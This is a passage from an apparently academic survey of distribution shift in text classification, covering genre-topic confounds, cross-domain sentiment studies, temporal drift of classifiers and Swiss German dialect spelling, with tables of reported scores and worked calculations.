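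They trained a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, on 2.3 million British web pages. It found 25 topics, such as health, sport and law. For each topic, they built two training sets with equal numbers of texts from every genre. One set contained the texts that scored highest on the topic, and the other those that scored lowest. They trained a classifier on each set and tested both on new texts about the topic.

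This is a good design because the two classifiers take the same test. If sports texts were simply hard to classify, both would do badly. The scores are averages over all 25 topics, measured in F1, which combines the share of a genre's texts that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions that are correct:

| Model | Training texts per genre | F1, trained on the test topic | F1, trained on other topics |
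|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (large) | 30 | 77.0 | 52.1 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 1,000 | 94.9 | 78.8 |
| BERT (large) | 30 | 79.5 | 49.9 |
| BERT (large) | 1,000 | 85.1 | 68.8 |

Both models scored about 16 points lower on a new topic when trained on 1,000 texts per genre, and 25 to 30 points lower when trained on 30. More training data reduced the drop, presumably because a larger sample has more topics in each genre.

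In the terms used earlier, this is a background shift that does serious harm. Topic doesn't determine whether a text is a review, but genre and topic were correlated in the training data, where the news was more often about markets and politics and the reviews were more often about entertainment and the arts. The classifier couldn't learn from that data that the correlation was accidental.

A second experiment supports this explanation. Roussinov and Sharoff used T5, a model that generates text, to write artificial training texts in each genre about the missing topic. RoBERTa's score rose from 78.8 to 81.7, recovering less than a fifth of the loss. Artificial texts generated without controlling the topic had almost no effect (79.0), so the gain came from the topic, not the extra text.

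The main weakness of the study is that every genre comes from a single source. All the reviews are from Amazon, and all the encyclopedia articles are from Wikipedia. A classifier could identify the reviews by recognising the habits of Amazon customers. The score of 94.9 may therefore partly reflect how well the classifier recognises websites, and we can't tell how it would do on film reviews from a newspaper. Some combinations of genre and topic are also scarce. Texts about law are mostly news, so the "most legal" reviews may have little to do with law.

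Roussinov and Sharoff also ran a small test with ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5 at the time. They gave it five examples of each of two genres and asked it to list at least three criteria that separate them, then apply those criteria to a new text. It got 83% right when the examples were about the same topic as the new text and 42% when they weren't. People got 88%. Guessing between two genres gives 50% on average, so with only 72 items, 42% is about what you'd get by chance.

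The criteria it produced help explain the failure. Some were sensible, such as whether the tone was objective. Others were about the topic, such as that the texts in one class were about musicians, and these appeared more often when the examples were off-topic. The smaller models seem to make the same mistake, but here you can see it in the written criteria. The test dates from March and April 2023, and a current model might well choose better criteria, so the 42% is only of historical interest.

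### Product categories on Amazon

Work on sentiment, by contrast, has mostly held the document type fixed. The classic study, *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira, 2007), used Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Each category has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews. Reviews with more than three stars count as positive and those with fewer as negative, and three-star reviews are left out. The product therefore changes while the site, document type, labelling rule and class proportions stay the same.

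Structural correspondence learning (SCL) relies on the assumption that some words, called pivots, work the same way in every product category. For example, "terrible" is negative for a book and for a blender. Other words belong to one category, such as "well-written" for books and "reliable" for electronics. SCL trains a small classifier for each pivot to predict, from the other words in a review, whether the pivot occurs. If "well-written" and "reliable" tend to appear with the same pivots, SCL treats them as similar. It needs labelled reviews only from the old category, plus unlabelled reviews from the new one.

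Mansour, Refaei and colleagues (2013), in *Revisiting The Old Kitchen Sink*, compare the published SCL results with simpler methods of their own:

| Target category | Trained on the target | SCL | SCL-MI (a variant) | Trained on the three other categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 81.5% | 72.8% | 74.6% | 79.0% |
| DVDs | 83.0% | 74.6% | 76.3% | 82.5% |
| Electronics | 84.5% | 78.4% | 78.9% | 79.5% |
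| Kitchen | 83.5% | 80.8% | 82.1% | 80.0% |

The first and last columns come from classifiers that Mansour and colleagues trained themselves. The SCL figures summarise, for each target, transfer from one category at a time, so they combine results from easy and hard pairs.

Even with adaptation, classifiers scored about 7 points lower on book and DVD reviews than classifiers trained on the right category. For kitchen appliances, the gap was between 1 and 3 points. A plausible reason is that kitchen appliances are similar to electronics, another of the categories, because both include machines that break and need cleaning, while books have no close match except perhaps DVDs. Each test set has only 400 reviews, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

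As the last column shows, training on all three other categories beat SCL-MI on three of the four targets. Mansour and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't direct, because their classifier learned from three categories and SCL from one. Still, a developer with labelled reviews of many products may gain more from merging them than from a clever method for adapting one category to another.

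Mansour and colleagues repeated this with 27 domains: 25 Amazon categories, hotel reviews and tweets. On most domains, a classifier trained on the other 26 did about as well as one trained on that domain. On hotel reviews it scored 96.0%, compared with 95.2% for the classifier trained on hotel reviews, but on video games it scored 90.1%, compared with 95.8% for the one trained on video games. These scores are high partly because the reviews all had either one star or five, so their opinions were usually clear.

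### Why "unpredictable" can be praise or criticism

"Unpredictable" is usually praise for a plot but a criticism of a car's steering. Blitzer, Foster and Kakade (2011) give a similar example, "plot is very predictable", as a complaint about a book. In a review of an oven, "predictable" would more likely be a compliment. The sentiment changes because the word only describes how much surprise there is, and people want surprise from a story but not from a machine.

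To see what this does to a simple classifier, suppose "unpredictable" occurs in 100 film reviews, of which 80 are positive, and in 100 car reviews, of which 10 are positive. A classifier that adds up evidence from separate words learns a weight for each of them. If the classes are balanced overall, the weight from film reviews is

log(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39

and the weight from car reviews would be

log(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ −2.20

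Because a positive weight counts towards the label "positive", the film classifier treats a complaint about steering as praise. It labels the whole review correctly only if other words outweigh this mistake.

The kind of shift depends on what you count as the input. If the input is the single word, P(Y|X) has changed, so this is concept shift. If the input is the whole sentence "the steering is unpredictable", this is covariate shift, because the sentence was always a complaint but never appeared in the film reviews. A model that takes whole sentences as input can classify it correctly if it has learned from other text what steering is. But if the entire review is "Unpredictable!", the same text has different labels for a film and a car, and no model can classify it unless it is also given the product type.

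Researchers disagree about how much words that switch polarity between domains matter in practice. *Detecting Domain Polarity-Changes of Words in a Sentiment Lexicon* (2020) starts with a general list of 2,006 positive and 4,783 negative words and looks for those that switch polarity in reviews of fridges, blenders and washing machines and in tweets about films. But Mansour and colleagues conclude that the familiar anecdotal claim about such words "is not borne out empirically".

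Both can be right, because a few words may change sentiment without much effect on average accuracy when most reviews also contain words like "great" or "awful". The one-star and five-star reviews that Mansour and colleagues used probably contain many such words. Words that change sentiment should matter more in short or lukewarm texts, where there is less evidence to correct the error.

### From reviews to social media

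Mejova and Srinivasan (2012), in *Crossing Media Streams with Sentiment*, did for sentiment roughly what van der Wees and colleagues later did for translation. They chose 37 topics, each a particular film, album, phone, computer game or restaurant, and collected reviews, blog posts and tweets about all of them. Each source had its own mix of opinions:

| Source | Texts on topic | Positive | Negative | Mixed | No sentiment | Unclear |
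|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 3,589 | 77% | 11% | 12% | – | – |
| Blog posts | 1,111 | 56% | 5% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Tweets | 2,840 | 36% | 7% | 5% | 45% | 7% |

The topics are the same, but the share of positive texts is half as large in tweets as in reviews. Almost half the tweets express no opinion, for example because they only pass on news. A classifier trained on reviews with the labels "positive", "negative" and "mixed" has no correct label for these tweets. Tweets therefore differ from the reviews in style and class proportions, and they also include a class that the reviews lack.

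Differences between document types also depend on the product. Tweets about phones were negative 21% of the time, compared with 7% for blog posts about phones. For films, the figure was 7% for both tweets and blog posts.

Mejova and Srinivasan used logistic regression classifiers whose features were sequences of up to three words. They report that a classifier trained on another source could match or outperform one trained on the target source, and that reviews and tweets were the best training material. If so, a change of document type need not make a classifier perform worse.

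I would expect a classifier to do best on the kind of text it learned from, so the result needs explaining.

The blog posts include only 59 negative examples, compared with 404 in the reviews, so a classifier trained on blogs had little chance to learn to recognize complaints. When separating positive from negative, annotators also agreed less about blog posts (average correlation 0.31) than about tweets (0.54). A classifier may do better when trained on a larger, cleaner dataset from a different source than on a small, noisy one from the same source as the test data.

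The labels mean slightly different things in each source. Review labels come from star ratings, while labels for blog posts and tweets come from crowd workers who read the text. If a reviewer summarises a film without comment and gives it four stars, the review is labelled positive, but a crowd worker would probably mark the same text as having no sentiment. This is a concept shift caused by the labelling rather than by the way people write on Twitter.

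This problem is worse with the tweets that Mansour and colleagues used. Their labels came from moods, with "joviality" and "serenity" counted as positive and "fatigue", "hostility" and "sadness" as negative. Recognising a cheerful tweet is a different task from recognising a favourable product review, so a drop in accuracy between reviews and tweets would partly reflect the change of task.

### The text datasets in WILDS

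WILDS is a collection of ten datasets with distribution shifts from real applications rather than artificial ones such as added noise. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) uses six of them, including two for text classification, Amazon and CivilComments. In Amazon, the classifier predicts the star rating of a review, and the test reviews come from people who wrote none of the training reviews. In CivilComments, the classifier predicts whether an online comment is toxic, and its performance is measured separately on comments that mention different groups of people, such as members of a religion.

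In Amazon, a "domain" is one reviewer. A change of reviewer can involve concept shift, because one person gives a "good" product four stars and another gives it five. In CivilComments, the groups also appear in training, but in different proportions and with different shares of toxic comments. A classifier can learn to treat the mere mention of a group as a sign of toxicity, much as the genre classifiers learned to treat a topic as a sign of genre. Neither dataset tests a change of document type, and neither is mainly about a change of subject.

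Seligmann and colleagues compared how well different methods of estimating uncertainty work under such shifts. Combining several models generally improved accuracy and calibration, but it could fail for large language models fine-tuned on a task, possibly because all the copies start from the same pre-trained network and so make similar mistakes. In that setting, the most accurate method learns a range of values, instead of a single value, for each weight in the last layer. SWAG, which builds its estimate from the weights that the network passes through during training, had the best calibration.

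Ensembles did well in the benchmark by Van Landeghem and colleagues, but ensembling may help fine-tuned networks less than small ones.

### Should the name of a dataset count as a domain?

Most experiments treat each named dataset, such as IMDb, Yelp or "Twitter", as a domain. Every text comes with its source, so nobody has to annotate its genre or topic. This definition also makes experiments easier to reproduce, because two teams are more likely to run nearly the same test if they train on IMDb and test on Yelp than if they train on "informal" texts and test on "formal" ones.

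Testing a classifier on data that differs from its training data in several ways at once can be realistic. A firm that starts to use its review classifier on tweets faces all the differences together, and it wants to know how much performance drops overall before it looks for the causes. Researchers also can't control for every difference. Plank charted the available grammatically annotated collections by language and type of text, and most combinations were empty. Dividing the texts further by the author's age or the date would leave even fewer in each category.

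The argument against relying on the source's name is that it doesn't tell you what changed. Plank's two Twitter datasets share a source name but differ by 25 points. *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (2020) recommends the word "variety" instead of "domain" for this reason, and cites earlier work that found social media to lie on a "continuum of similarity" rather than in a single category of bad English.

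IMDb and SST-2 are both sets of film reviews, so by subject they belong to one domain. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues' LSTM lost 26 points when it was trained on one and tested on the other, perhaps because the reviews differ in length or in who wrote them. Calling this result "cross-domain" suggests that a change of subject caused the drop, but the subject is one of the few things that stayed the same.

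The two positions are partly compatible, because a dataset name can identify a test without explaining its result. For IMDb and SST-2, a short note on document type, subject, length, authors, dates and labelling would rule out some explanations. Benchmarks such as BOSS also measure how similar the datasets are before pairing them. Finding out which of the remaining differences matters still requires changing one at a time, for instance by cutting the IMDb reviews to the length of those in SST-2 and testing the classifier again.

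## Temporal drift: when the language, the topics or the labels change

Texts change over time even if the website, document type and subject stay the same. This is called temporal drift. A classifier trained on a newspaper's articles from 2015 and still used ten years later will receive articles about people and events that nobody had heard of in 2015. Temporal drift affects nearly every classifier in use, because developers can only train on texts that already exist.

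### What time changes

| What changes | Example | Type of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Words and names | "2019-nCov", an early name for the COVID-19 virus, appears in comments about politics | covariate shift |
| Topics | A newspaper's technology section starts to cover crashes of self-driving cars | covariate shift |
| Class proportions | Republican politicians tweet more than twice as much as Democrats in 2015, and the ratio has reversed by 2020 | label shift |
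| Meanings of words | "Corona is everywhere this spring" is about beer in 2015 and about a virus in 2020 | concept shift |
| Labelling rule | A forum starts to count insults aimed at politicians as abuse | concept shift |
| Classes | A news site needs a label for articles about COVID-19 | novel class |

*Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification* (Röttger and Pierrehumbert, 2021) reports the virus's early name in Reddit comments from February 2020. The tweet ratio comes from a dataset that Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) compiled in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*.

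The table shows each change on its own, but one event often causes several of them. The pandemic brought new words, raised the share of articles about health, changed what "corona" usually refers to, and gave news sites a reason to add a label.

As with "unpredictable" in reviews, a change of meaning is a concept shift only if the text is too short to show which meaning applies, and paper titles can be that short. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for shifts over time, uses titles from the preprint server arXiv and gives the example of "neural network attack". The phrase was first popular in computer security and later became more common in machine learning. The same title could therefore have a different correct category today, even though its words still mean the same thing.

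Huang and Paul (2019), in *Neural Temporality Adaptation for Document Classification*, tried to measure how words change. They added the period number to every word, so that "flu" became "flu1" in the first period and "flu2" in the second. Then they trained a model that gives each word a vector based on its spelling and the words around it. The shared spelling keeps the vectors for "flu1" and "flu2" close together unless people use the word differently in the two periods. With these vectors, their classifier gained an average of 2.5 points of F1 on later texts, but another classifier gained only 0.5 and got worse on two of the six datasets.

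A word's vector can also move when its meaning stays the same. If people stop writing about flu vaccines and start writing about COVID-19 vaccines, the word "vaccine" has new neighbours but keeps its meaning.

### Training and testing by date

The standard experiment divides a dataset by date, trains a classifier on each period, and tests each classifier on every period. Huang and Paul's *Examining Temporality in Document Classification* (2018) did this with six collections, including hotel reviews, tweets about flu vaccination, and American party platforms from 1948 to 2016. The classifiers were logistic regressions on sequences of up to three words. Every period had the same number of training texts, because otherwise a period with more data would produce a better classifier.

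The results form a grid. The accuracies in this one are invented:

| Trained on | Tested on 2018 | Tested on 2020 | Tested on 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 90% | 80% | 84% |
| 2020 | 86% | 82% | 87% |
| 2022 | 83% | 79% | 91% |

The first row alone doesn't show how much less useful the 2018 classifier's training data have become, because some years' texts are harder than others. Its score drops 10 points on texts from 2020, but even the classifier trained on 2020 gets just 82% on them, only 2 points more. On texts from 2022, the 2018 classifier's score partly recovers, but it is 7 points below that of a classifier trained on 2022. Its training data have therefore become less useful even though its score went up.

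Let A(s→t) be the accuracy of a classifier trained on period s and tested on period t. The drop along a row is then the sum of two parts:

A(s→s) − A(s→t) = [A(s→s) − A(t→t)] + [A(t→t) − A(s→t)]

The first bracket measures how much harder the new period is for a newly trained classifier, and the second measures how much performance is lost by training on old data. The values are 10 = 8 + 2 from 2018 to 2020 and 6 = −1 + 7 from 2018 to 2022.

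In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) trained RoBERTa to find names in tweets, using tweets from a different year for each version. The four versions trained on tweets from 2014 to 2017 had F1 scores between 68 and 69 on tweets from 2018 and about 78 or 79 on tweets from 2019. The classifiers hadn't changed, so the 2019 tweets must have been easier.

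The second bracket can exaggerate how much old data hurts performance, because texts from the same period discuss the same events and often share authors. Röttger and Pierrehumbert trained BERT on one month of Reddit comments at a time and compared it with a control model trained on comments from all 36 months. On comments from its own month, each model beat the control by 5.1% on average, but on the following month's comments it led by only 1.1%. Developers can't train on future texts, so the smaller figure is more realistic.

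### How fast classifiers decay

Luu and colleagues ran more than 500 experiments on eight tasks, mostly with GPT-2. They kept the test period fixed, varied the training period, and fitted a line to the results. Its slope estimates how many points of F1 a classifier loses for each year between training and test. These are the slopes for five of the tasks:

| What the classifier predicts | Points of F1 lost per year |
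|---|---|
| Party of the politician who wrote a tweet | 7.72 |
| Publisher of a news article | 5.46 |
| Main angle of a news article, such as gun control | 0.98 |
| Whether a name in a tweet is a person, place or organisation | 0.96 |
| Number of stars in a Yelp review | 0.26 |

The classifier trained on politicians' tweets from 2015 scored 91.4 on tweets from that year and 48.4 on tweets from 2020. The 2020 score is no better than a coin toss, which would score about 49 if one party wrote twice as many tweets as the other. But a classifier trained on tweets from 2020 scored only 78.0 on that year's tweets, so about 13 of the 43 points were lost because the 2020 tweets are harder to classify, and about 30 because the training data was old.

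Röttger and Pierrehumbert found a much slower decline. Their classifiers predicted which of five political forums a Reddit comment came from. They trained a model on each of 36 months and tested every model on all 36 months. On comments from December 2019, the model trained on April 2017 had an F1 score about 11% lower than the model trained on December 2019. The task is hard, with scores around 43 where guessing would give 20, so the 11% drop is a loss of roughly 5 points over 32 months.

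Classifiers trained on recent texts also do worse on old ones. Röttger and Pierrehumbert report that models do better on the past than on the future, perhaps because people keep mentioning an event for a while after it happens but can't mention it beforehand. The difference is highly significant in their test on all pairs of months. But in the nine months for which they print results, the average difference is reversed: models are 3.4% below the control on past months and 2.7% below it on future ones. The asymmetry is therefore probably small.

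Agarwal and Nenkova found classifiers whose performance improved over time. The table shows F1 for two of their tasks: classifying Amazon reviews from 2001 to 2018 as positive or negative, and predicting the section of *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2004. They divided both datasets into three-year periods.

| Task | Network | Oldest classifier, second period | Oldest classifier, last period | Newest classifier, last period |
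|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | LSTM without pre-training | 41.6 | 37.7 | 59.7 |
| Sentiment | RoBERTa | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| News section | LSTM without pre-training | 59.7 | 48.0 | 68.6 |
| News section | RoBERTa | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

The RoBERTa classifier trained on reviews from 2001 to 2003 scored 4 points higher on reviews from 2016 to 2018 than on those from 2004 to 2006. But on the 2016 to 2018 reviews, a classifier trained on reviews from 2013 to 2015 scored 5 points higher than the first one.

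Part of the 4-point rise could come from label shift. The sentiment scores are F1 for negative reviews only, which goes up when negative reviews become more common. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of negative reviews and wrongly flags 5% of positive ones. Its F1 is 80 if 20% of the reviews are negative and about 83 if 30% are, even though the classifier hasn't changed. The 5-point gap doesn't have this problem, because it compares two classifiers on the same test set.

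Wild-Time tests DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on two text tasks. The first is classifying *HuffPost* headlines into 11 news categories. Accuracy was 79.4% on held-out headlines from the training years, up to 2015, and 70.4% on later ones. The second is classifying paper titles into 172 research categories, where accuracy fell from 53.8% to 45.9%.

We can't infer from these drops how common decay is, because Yao and colleagues included only datasets on which performance fell substantially. They left out a weather dataset partly because it showed no clear gap.

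None of the 13 training methods tested was consistently better than ordinary training. Training on the years in order, with the most recent last, did raise accuracy on later paper titles from 45.9% to 50.3%, but it didn't help with the headlines.

### Why the studies disagree

Luu and colleagues conclude that old training data have a measurable effect on most tasks, whereas Agarwal and Nenkova say that deterioration is not necessarily a concern. Much of this disagreement is about what to measure. Agarwal and Nenkova track one classifier over time, and argue that tests on a single fixed period can't show deterioration. Luu and colleagues fix the test period because some periods are harder than others.

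Both are right, but for different decisions. You can judge whether an existing classifier is still good enough from its score on new texts, whatever the reason for that score. To decide whether to pay for new labels, you need to know how much better a newly trained classifier would be.

Measured per year, the two studies' results for sentiment are similar. RoBERTa's 5-point gap on Amazon reviews built up over 12 years, or about 0.4 points a year, and Luu and colleagues found 0.26 points a year for Yelp.

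The remaining differences seem to depend mostly on the task, particularly on whether the text shows the label. Customers usually say in a review whether they were happy, and words like "terrible" stay negative for decades. People rarely state their party in a tweet, so the classifier has to rely on clues such as which policies they attack, and these can change when a different party takes office. Predicting a publisher poses a similar problem. This explanation fits the Reddit results less well, because the forum is also a fact about the source but the decline was moderate. The explanation is also based on only a handful of tasks.

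Changing class proportions don't explain why some classifiers decay faster than others. Luu and colleagues gave every publisher the same number of articles in their data, and the publisher classifier still decayed quickly. The proportions of the news angles changed noticeably, but the classifier that predicted the angle lost only about a point a year.

The size of the drop also depends on the model. Agarwal and Nenkova found that old labels lowered the scores of an LSTM without pre-training by 22 points on sentiment and 21 on news sections. The drops were 9 and 12 points for BERT, and 5 and 8 for RoBERTa. This may explain why older studies, which used word counts or untrained word vectors, often reported severe decay. Luu and colleagues saw similar patterns for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 in preliminary tests, so the choice of pre-trained model probably matters less than whether the model is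 pre-trained at all.

### The date of the labels and the date of the pre-training text

A pre-trained classifier has at least two dates, one for its labelled data and one for the unlabelled text used in pre-training. Luu and colleagues, and separately Röttger and Pierrehumbert, compared the effects of these dates by continuing the pre-training on unlabelled text from chosen periods before training on the labels.

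| Task | Gain in F1 from better-dated labels | Gain from better-dated unlabelled text |
|---|---|---|
| Party, tweets from 2020 | 29.6 | 3.3 |
| Type of scientific term, abstracts from 2010–2016 | 15.3 | 0.4 |
| Political forum, Reddit | 2.2 | 0.0 |

In the first two rows, the gains come from replacing old data with data from the test period, and the unlabelled text is tested with old labels. In the Reddit row, the gains come from replacing data spread over all 36 months with data from the test month alone.

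The date of the labels mattered far more in all three. For the scientific terms, extra pre-training on scientific abstracts raised the score by about 9 points, and the gain was almost the same whether the abstracts were from the 1980s and 1990s or from the 2010s.

Röttger and Pierrehumbert looked into why recent unlabelled text helped so little. It made BERT better at filling in hidden words, especially names in the news, such as Kavanaugh, whose nomination to the US Supreme Court was a major story in September 2018. But people in all five forums wrote about him, so his name didn't help identify the forum. The way each forum talked about such people might have helped more. When President Trump fired Rex Tillerson, his secretary of state, one forum user was sympathetic and another insulted him. The unlabelled text came from general news forums, so it couldn't teach BERT which forum used which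 tone.

They expect recent text to help more if an event concerns only one class, or if decades separate the training and test texts.

Agarwal and Nenkova tested the effect of the pre-training date in another way. GloVe, a list of word vectors published in 2014, and ELMo, a model whose pre-training text dates from 2011 or earlier, both predate the Amazon reviews of 2016 to 2018, yet classifiers built on them didn't decline on those reviews. A classifier built on RoBERTa did decline on *New York Times* articles, even though the dates of RoBERTa's pre-training text overlap with those of the articles. These results suggest that classifiers don't automatically get worse on text written after the cutoff, the date at which the pre-training data end. The test wasn't controlled, though, because nobody trained the same model with two different cutoffs.

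You could also use a newer model instead of collecting new labels. On the news sections, a classifier with GloVe vectors trained on recent labels scored 78.1 on the last period, while RoBERTa trained on labels 12 years older scored 78.2.

All of these models date from 2019 or earlier. Many developers now give a large language model a written list of the labels and ask it to choose one. The model may then have no labelled training data for the task, which leaves its pretraining cutoff as the main date that could matter. The experiments above can't show how much the cutoff matters, because they all relied on labelled examples. A fair test would need two models with different cutoffs, and texts written before, between and after those cutoffs. With only one model, a lower score on texts written after the cutoff could mean that those texts are harder.

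### Classes that appear and disappear

Most of these experiments leave out new classes by design. Yao and colleagues kept only the *HuffPost* categories that appear in every year, and Röttger and Pierrehumbert used the same five forums throughout. Their results therefore measure only how well a classifier applies the same labels over time.

*A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples of classes that emerge over time. Journalists started writing about COVID-19 after the outbreak began in December 2019. An authorship classifier receives texts by new authors who were not in its training data, and users ask a chatbot to play music when it can only book flights and check the weather.

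A developer's options depend on how much they know about the new class. If they know its name but have no examples, they can use zero-shot classification. One version uses a model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, and tests whether "This text is about COVID-19" follows from the article. The developer can add a class by writing one new sentence. If nobody knows the class exists, the classifier can at best reject its texts as unknown, and a further step can group the rejected texts into possible new classes.

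The same class can go through all these stages. In November 2019 nobody could have named COVID-19 as a topic. A few months later, editors knew the name but had few labelled articles, and by the end of 2020 they had plenty.

Classes can also disappear. Reddit closed two of the five political forums in June 2020, so no new comment can have either forum's label. For a classifier trained on the Reddit data, this is an extreme label shift, because the share of two classes dropped to zero. Every new comment still has a correct label, but the classifier can wrongly predict one of the closed forums.

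### When does a text become out-of-distribution?

Drift is mostly gradual, so a classifier's texts rarely become OOD on a particular day. Yao and colleagues describe the data as a series of dates, each with its own distribution, though neighbouring dates can have the same one. The researcher then chooses where training ends and testing begins.

The simplest criterion counts any text written after the training period as OOD. It needs no labels, and anyone can apply it in the same way. But if the training period ends on 31 December, an article from that day is ID and one from 1 January is OOD, even if they're about the same event. The criterion also assumes that texts differ more from the training data as time passes, which isn't always true. Kavanaugh's name occurred in none of the Reddit test comments from 2017, in about 107 of 5,000 in September 2018, and in at most nine per month after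 December 2018. In this respect, comments from 2019 were closer to those from 2017 than to those from 2018.

Seasons also cause changes that later reverse. People may describe hotels differently in winter and in summer, so a January review could resemble last January's reviews more than last July's. In 2018 experiments, Huang and Paul gave a classifier separate weights for each season. On the final time period, its F1 rose from 0.78 to 0.86 for news about the economy and from 0.89 to 0.92 for hotel reviews, but fell slightly for music reviews.

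A second criterion is a drop in accuracy. It measures what users care about, but it needs fresh labels, and often many of them. If a classifier is right 90% of the time and you label 500 new texts a month, chance alone will often move the result by more than a point:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 0.013

You could easily miss a real drop of 2 points. The criterion also doesn't distinguish harder texts from different ones, as in the invented grid. And it makes OOD status depend on the classifier as much as on the text. By this criterion, the Amazon reviews from 2016 to 2018 would be OOD for the LSTM without pre-training, whose score fell, and ID for RoBERTa, whose score rose.

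A statistical change test compares new texts with old ones and asks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Suppose a word occurs in 100 of 5,000 comments one month and in 140 of 5,000 the next. With p as the share of comments containing the word in both months together, the test statistic is

z = (0.028 − 0.020) / √(p(1 − p)(1/5000 + 1/5000)) ≈ 2.6

Chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. With 10 and 14 comments out of 500, the shares are still 2% and 2.8%, but z is only 0.8, well within chance. Significance therefore depends on the sample size, and with enough texts almost any two months will differ significantly. Testing 10,000 words a month at the 1% level would also produce about 100 false alarms on average.

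The test needs no labels, so it is easy to use as a warning. But it would have flagged Kavanaugh's name, even though the name didn't help identify the forum. It would also miss a new rule about what counts as abuse if people kept writing the same comments.

A fixed date seems the best way to define out-of-distribution data here, as long as researchers state the date and report results separately for each later period, so readers can see how quickly performance changes. Huang and Paul similarly recommend using the most recent texts in a dataset as test data. A random split mixes dates, so it measures how well a classifier would have done in the past. A test that detects change is more useful for deciding when to label some new texts, and accuracy on those texts shows whether the change does any harm.

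## Dialects and closely related languages: German and Swiss German

Two reviews of the same film, written on the same day, can differ greatly if one is in Standard German and the other is in the dialect of Bern. Ulmer and colleagues list text in another dialect as a possible kind of OOD text. Whether the Bernese review is OOD for a classifier described only as "German" depends on which varieties of German are in its training data.

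### Why the name of a language doesn't settle what is ID

The distinction between a dialect and a language is partly social. Danes and Norwegians can read much of each other's writing, but they have separate states, schools and dictionaries, so we call Danish and Norwegian separate languages. People often call Cantonese and Mandarin dialects of Chinese, although someone who speaks only one can't follow a conversation in the other.

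Faisal, Ahia and colleagues (2024) avoid the distinction between dialects and languages in their benchmark, *DIALECTBENCH*. They group 281 varieties into 40 clusters, mainly by common ancestry, and call every member of a cluster a "variety". Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, which have three official standards, are in one cluster.

What matters for a classifier is how much the texts differ. Faisal and colleagues measure the loss on a variety relative to the score on the best-resourced variety in its cluster:

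G = (S(standard) − S(variety)) / S(standard)

In one test, topic classifiers were trained on English sentences and applied to translations. Norwegian has two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk, and the same classifier scored about 2% higher on Nynorsk than on Bokmål. Between Northern and Central Kurdish, the drop in score was 61%. The Northern Kurdish texts use the Latin alphabet and the Central Kurdish texts use the Arabic one, so a classifier can do well on one kind of Kurdish and fail on the other.

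In Switzerland, most of the "German" that a classifier receives may be dialect. *The Swiss SMS Corpus* (Ueberwasser, 2015) describes 25,947 text messages that members of the public submitted in 2009 and 2010. Swiss German accounts for 41% of them and non-dialectal German for 28%. If both count as German, 59% of the German messages are in dialect. The senders chose to take part, so the share of dialect among all Swiss messages may differ.

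### How people write Swiss German

Around 5 million people speak Swiss German. The University of Zurich's *Swiss German PoS Tagging*, a web page about an annotated collection of texts, describes it as a dialect continuum, in which speech changes gradually from place to place. Swiss German has no standard spelling rules, and people write the way they speak. "Heute" (today) can be "hüt" in Bern and "höt" in Lucerne, and two people from the same town may also spell a word differently.

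The Swiss use Standard German for most newspapers, laws and contracts, and dialect mainly for informal messages. *SwissCoco2025* (Cieliebak, Gerber and Hürlimann, 2025) lists 30 public collections of Swiss texts and recordings. The written Swiss German in these collections comes mostly from text messages, WhatsApp chats, Facebook comments, local message boards and web pages. One exception is NOAH's Corpus, which includes news, blogs, Wikipedia articles and novels, but its latest version has only about 115,000 tokens.

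Dialect and document type tend to change together, so if a sentiment classifier trained on Standard German news does badly on Swiss German chats, either could be the cause. It might be better to train the classifier on the 9,700 labelled German tweets in the list and test it on the 2,800 labelled Swiss German sentences from Facebook and online chats. The document types would be more similar, though the platforms and topics would still differ. The best way to isolate the effect of dialect is to test the classifier on the same sentences in both varieties.

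### What an unfamiliar spelling does to a classifier

A transformer usually works with a fixed list of tokens built from its pre-training text. The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, gives frequent words their own token and splits rarer words into pieces called subwords.

Suppose the list contains "Dienste" (services) as one token. The Bernese spelling "Dienschtä" isn't on the list, so the tokenizer might split it into "Dien", "sch" and "tä" (an invented split, since real ones depend on the model). The network has a vector for each piece, but it learned the one for "sch" from thousands of unrelated words, such as "schön" (beautiful) and "Tisch" (table). The piece "tä" is rare, so the network learned its vector from little text. The later layers have to combine the three pieces into the meaning "services", although this combination may never have appeared in the training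 data.

Training on labelled texts adds to the problem. A classifier may learn that the token "Dienste" suggests the topic "technology", but this doesn't automatically carry over to the three pieces.

### Counting shared trigrams by hand

Character trigrams, or three-letter sequences, show how much two spellings have in common. *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (Blaschke, Winkler and Plank, 2025) includes a sentence from SwissDial, a collection of the same sentences in Standard German and eight Swiss dialects. In English it reads, "Because many services that we use today only work with the help of satellites." The table compares the Standard German and Bernese versions, ignoring capitals and punctuation and counting only trigrams within words.

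| Standard German | Bern | Shared trigrams |
|---|---|---|
| Denn | Denn | den, enn |
| viele | vili | – |
| Dienste | Dienschtä | die, ien, ens |
| die wir heute | wo mer hüt | – |
| nutzen | nutzä | nut, utz |
| funktionieren | funktionierä | fun, unk, nkt, kti, tio, ion, oni, nie, ier |
| nur | numä | – |
| mit | mit | mit |
| Hilfe von | Hiuf vo | – |
| Satelliten | Satellitä | sat, ate, tel, ell, lli, lit |

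The German sentence has 43 different trigrams and the Bernese one has 38, of which 23 occur in both. The Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared trigrams by the number that occur in at least one of the sentences:

23 / (43 + 38 − 23) = 23/58 ≈ 0.40

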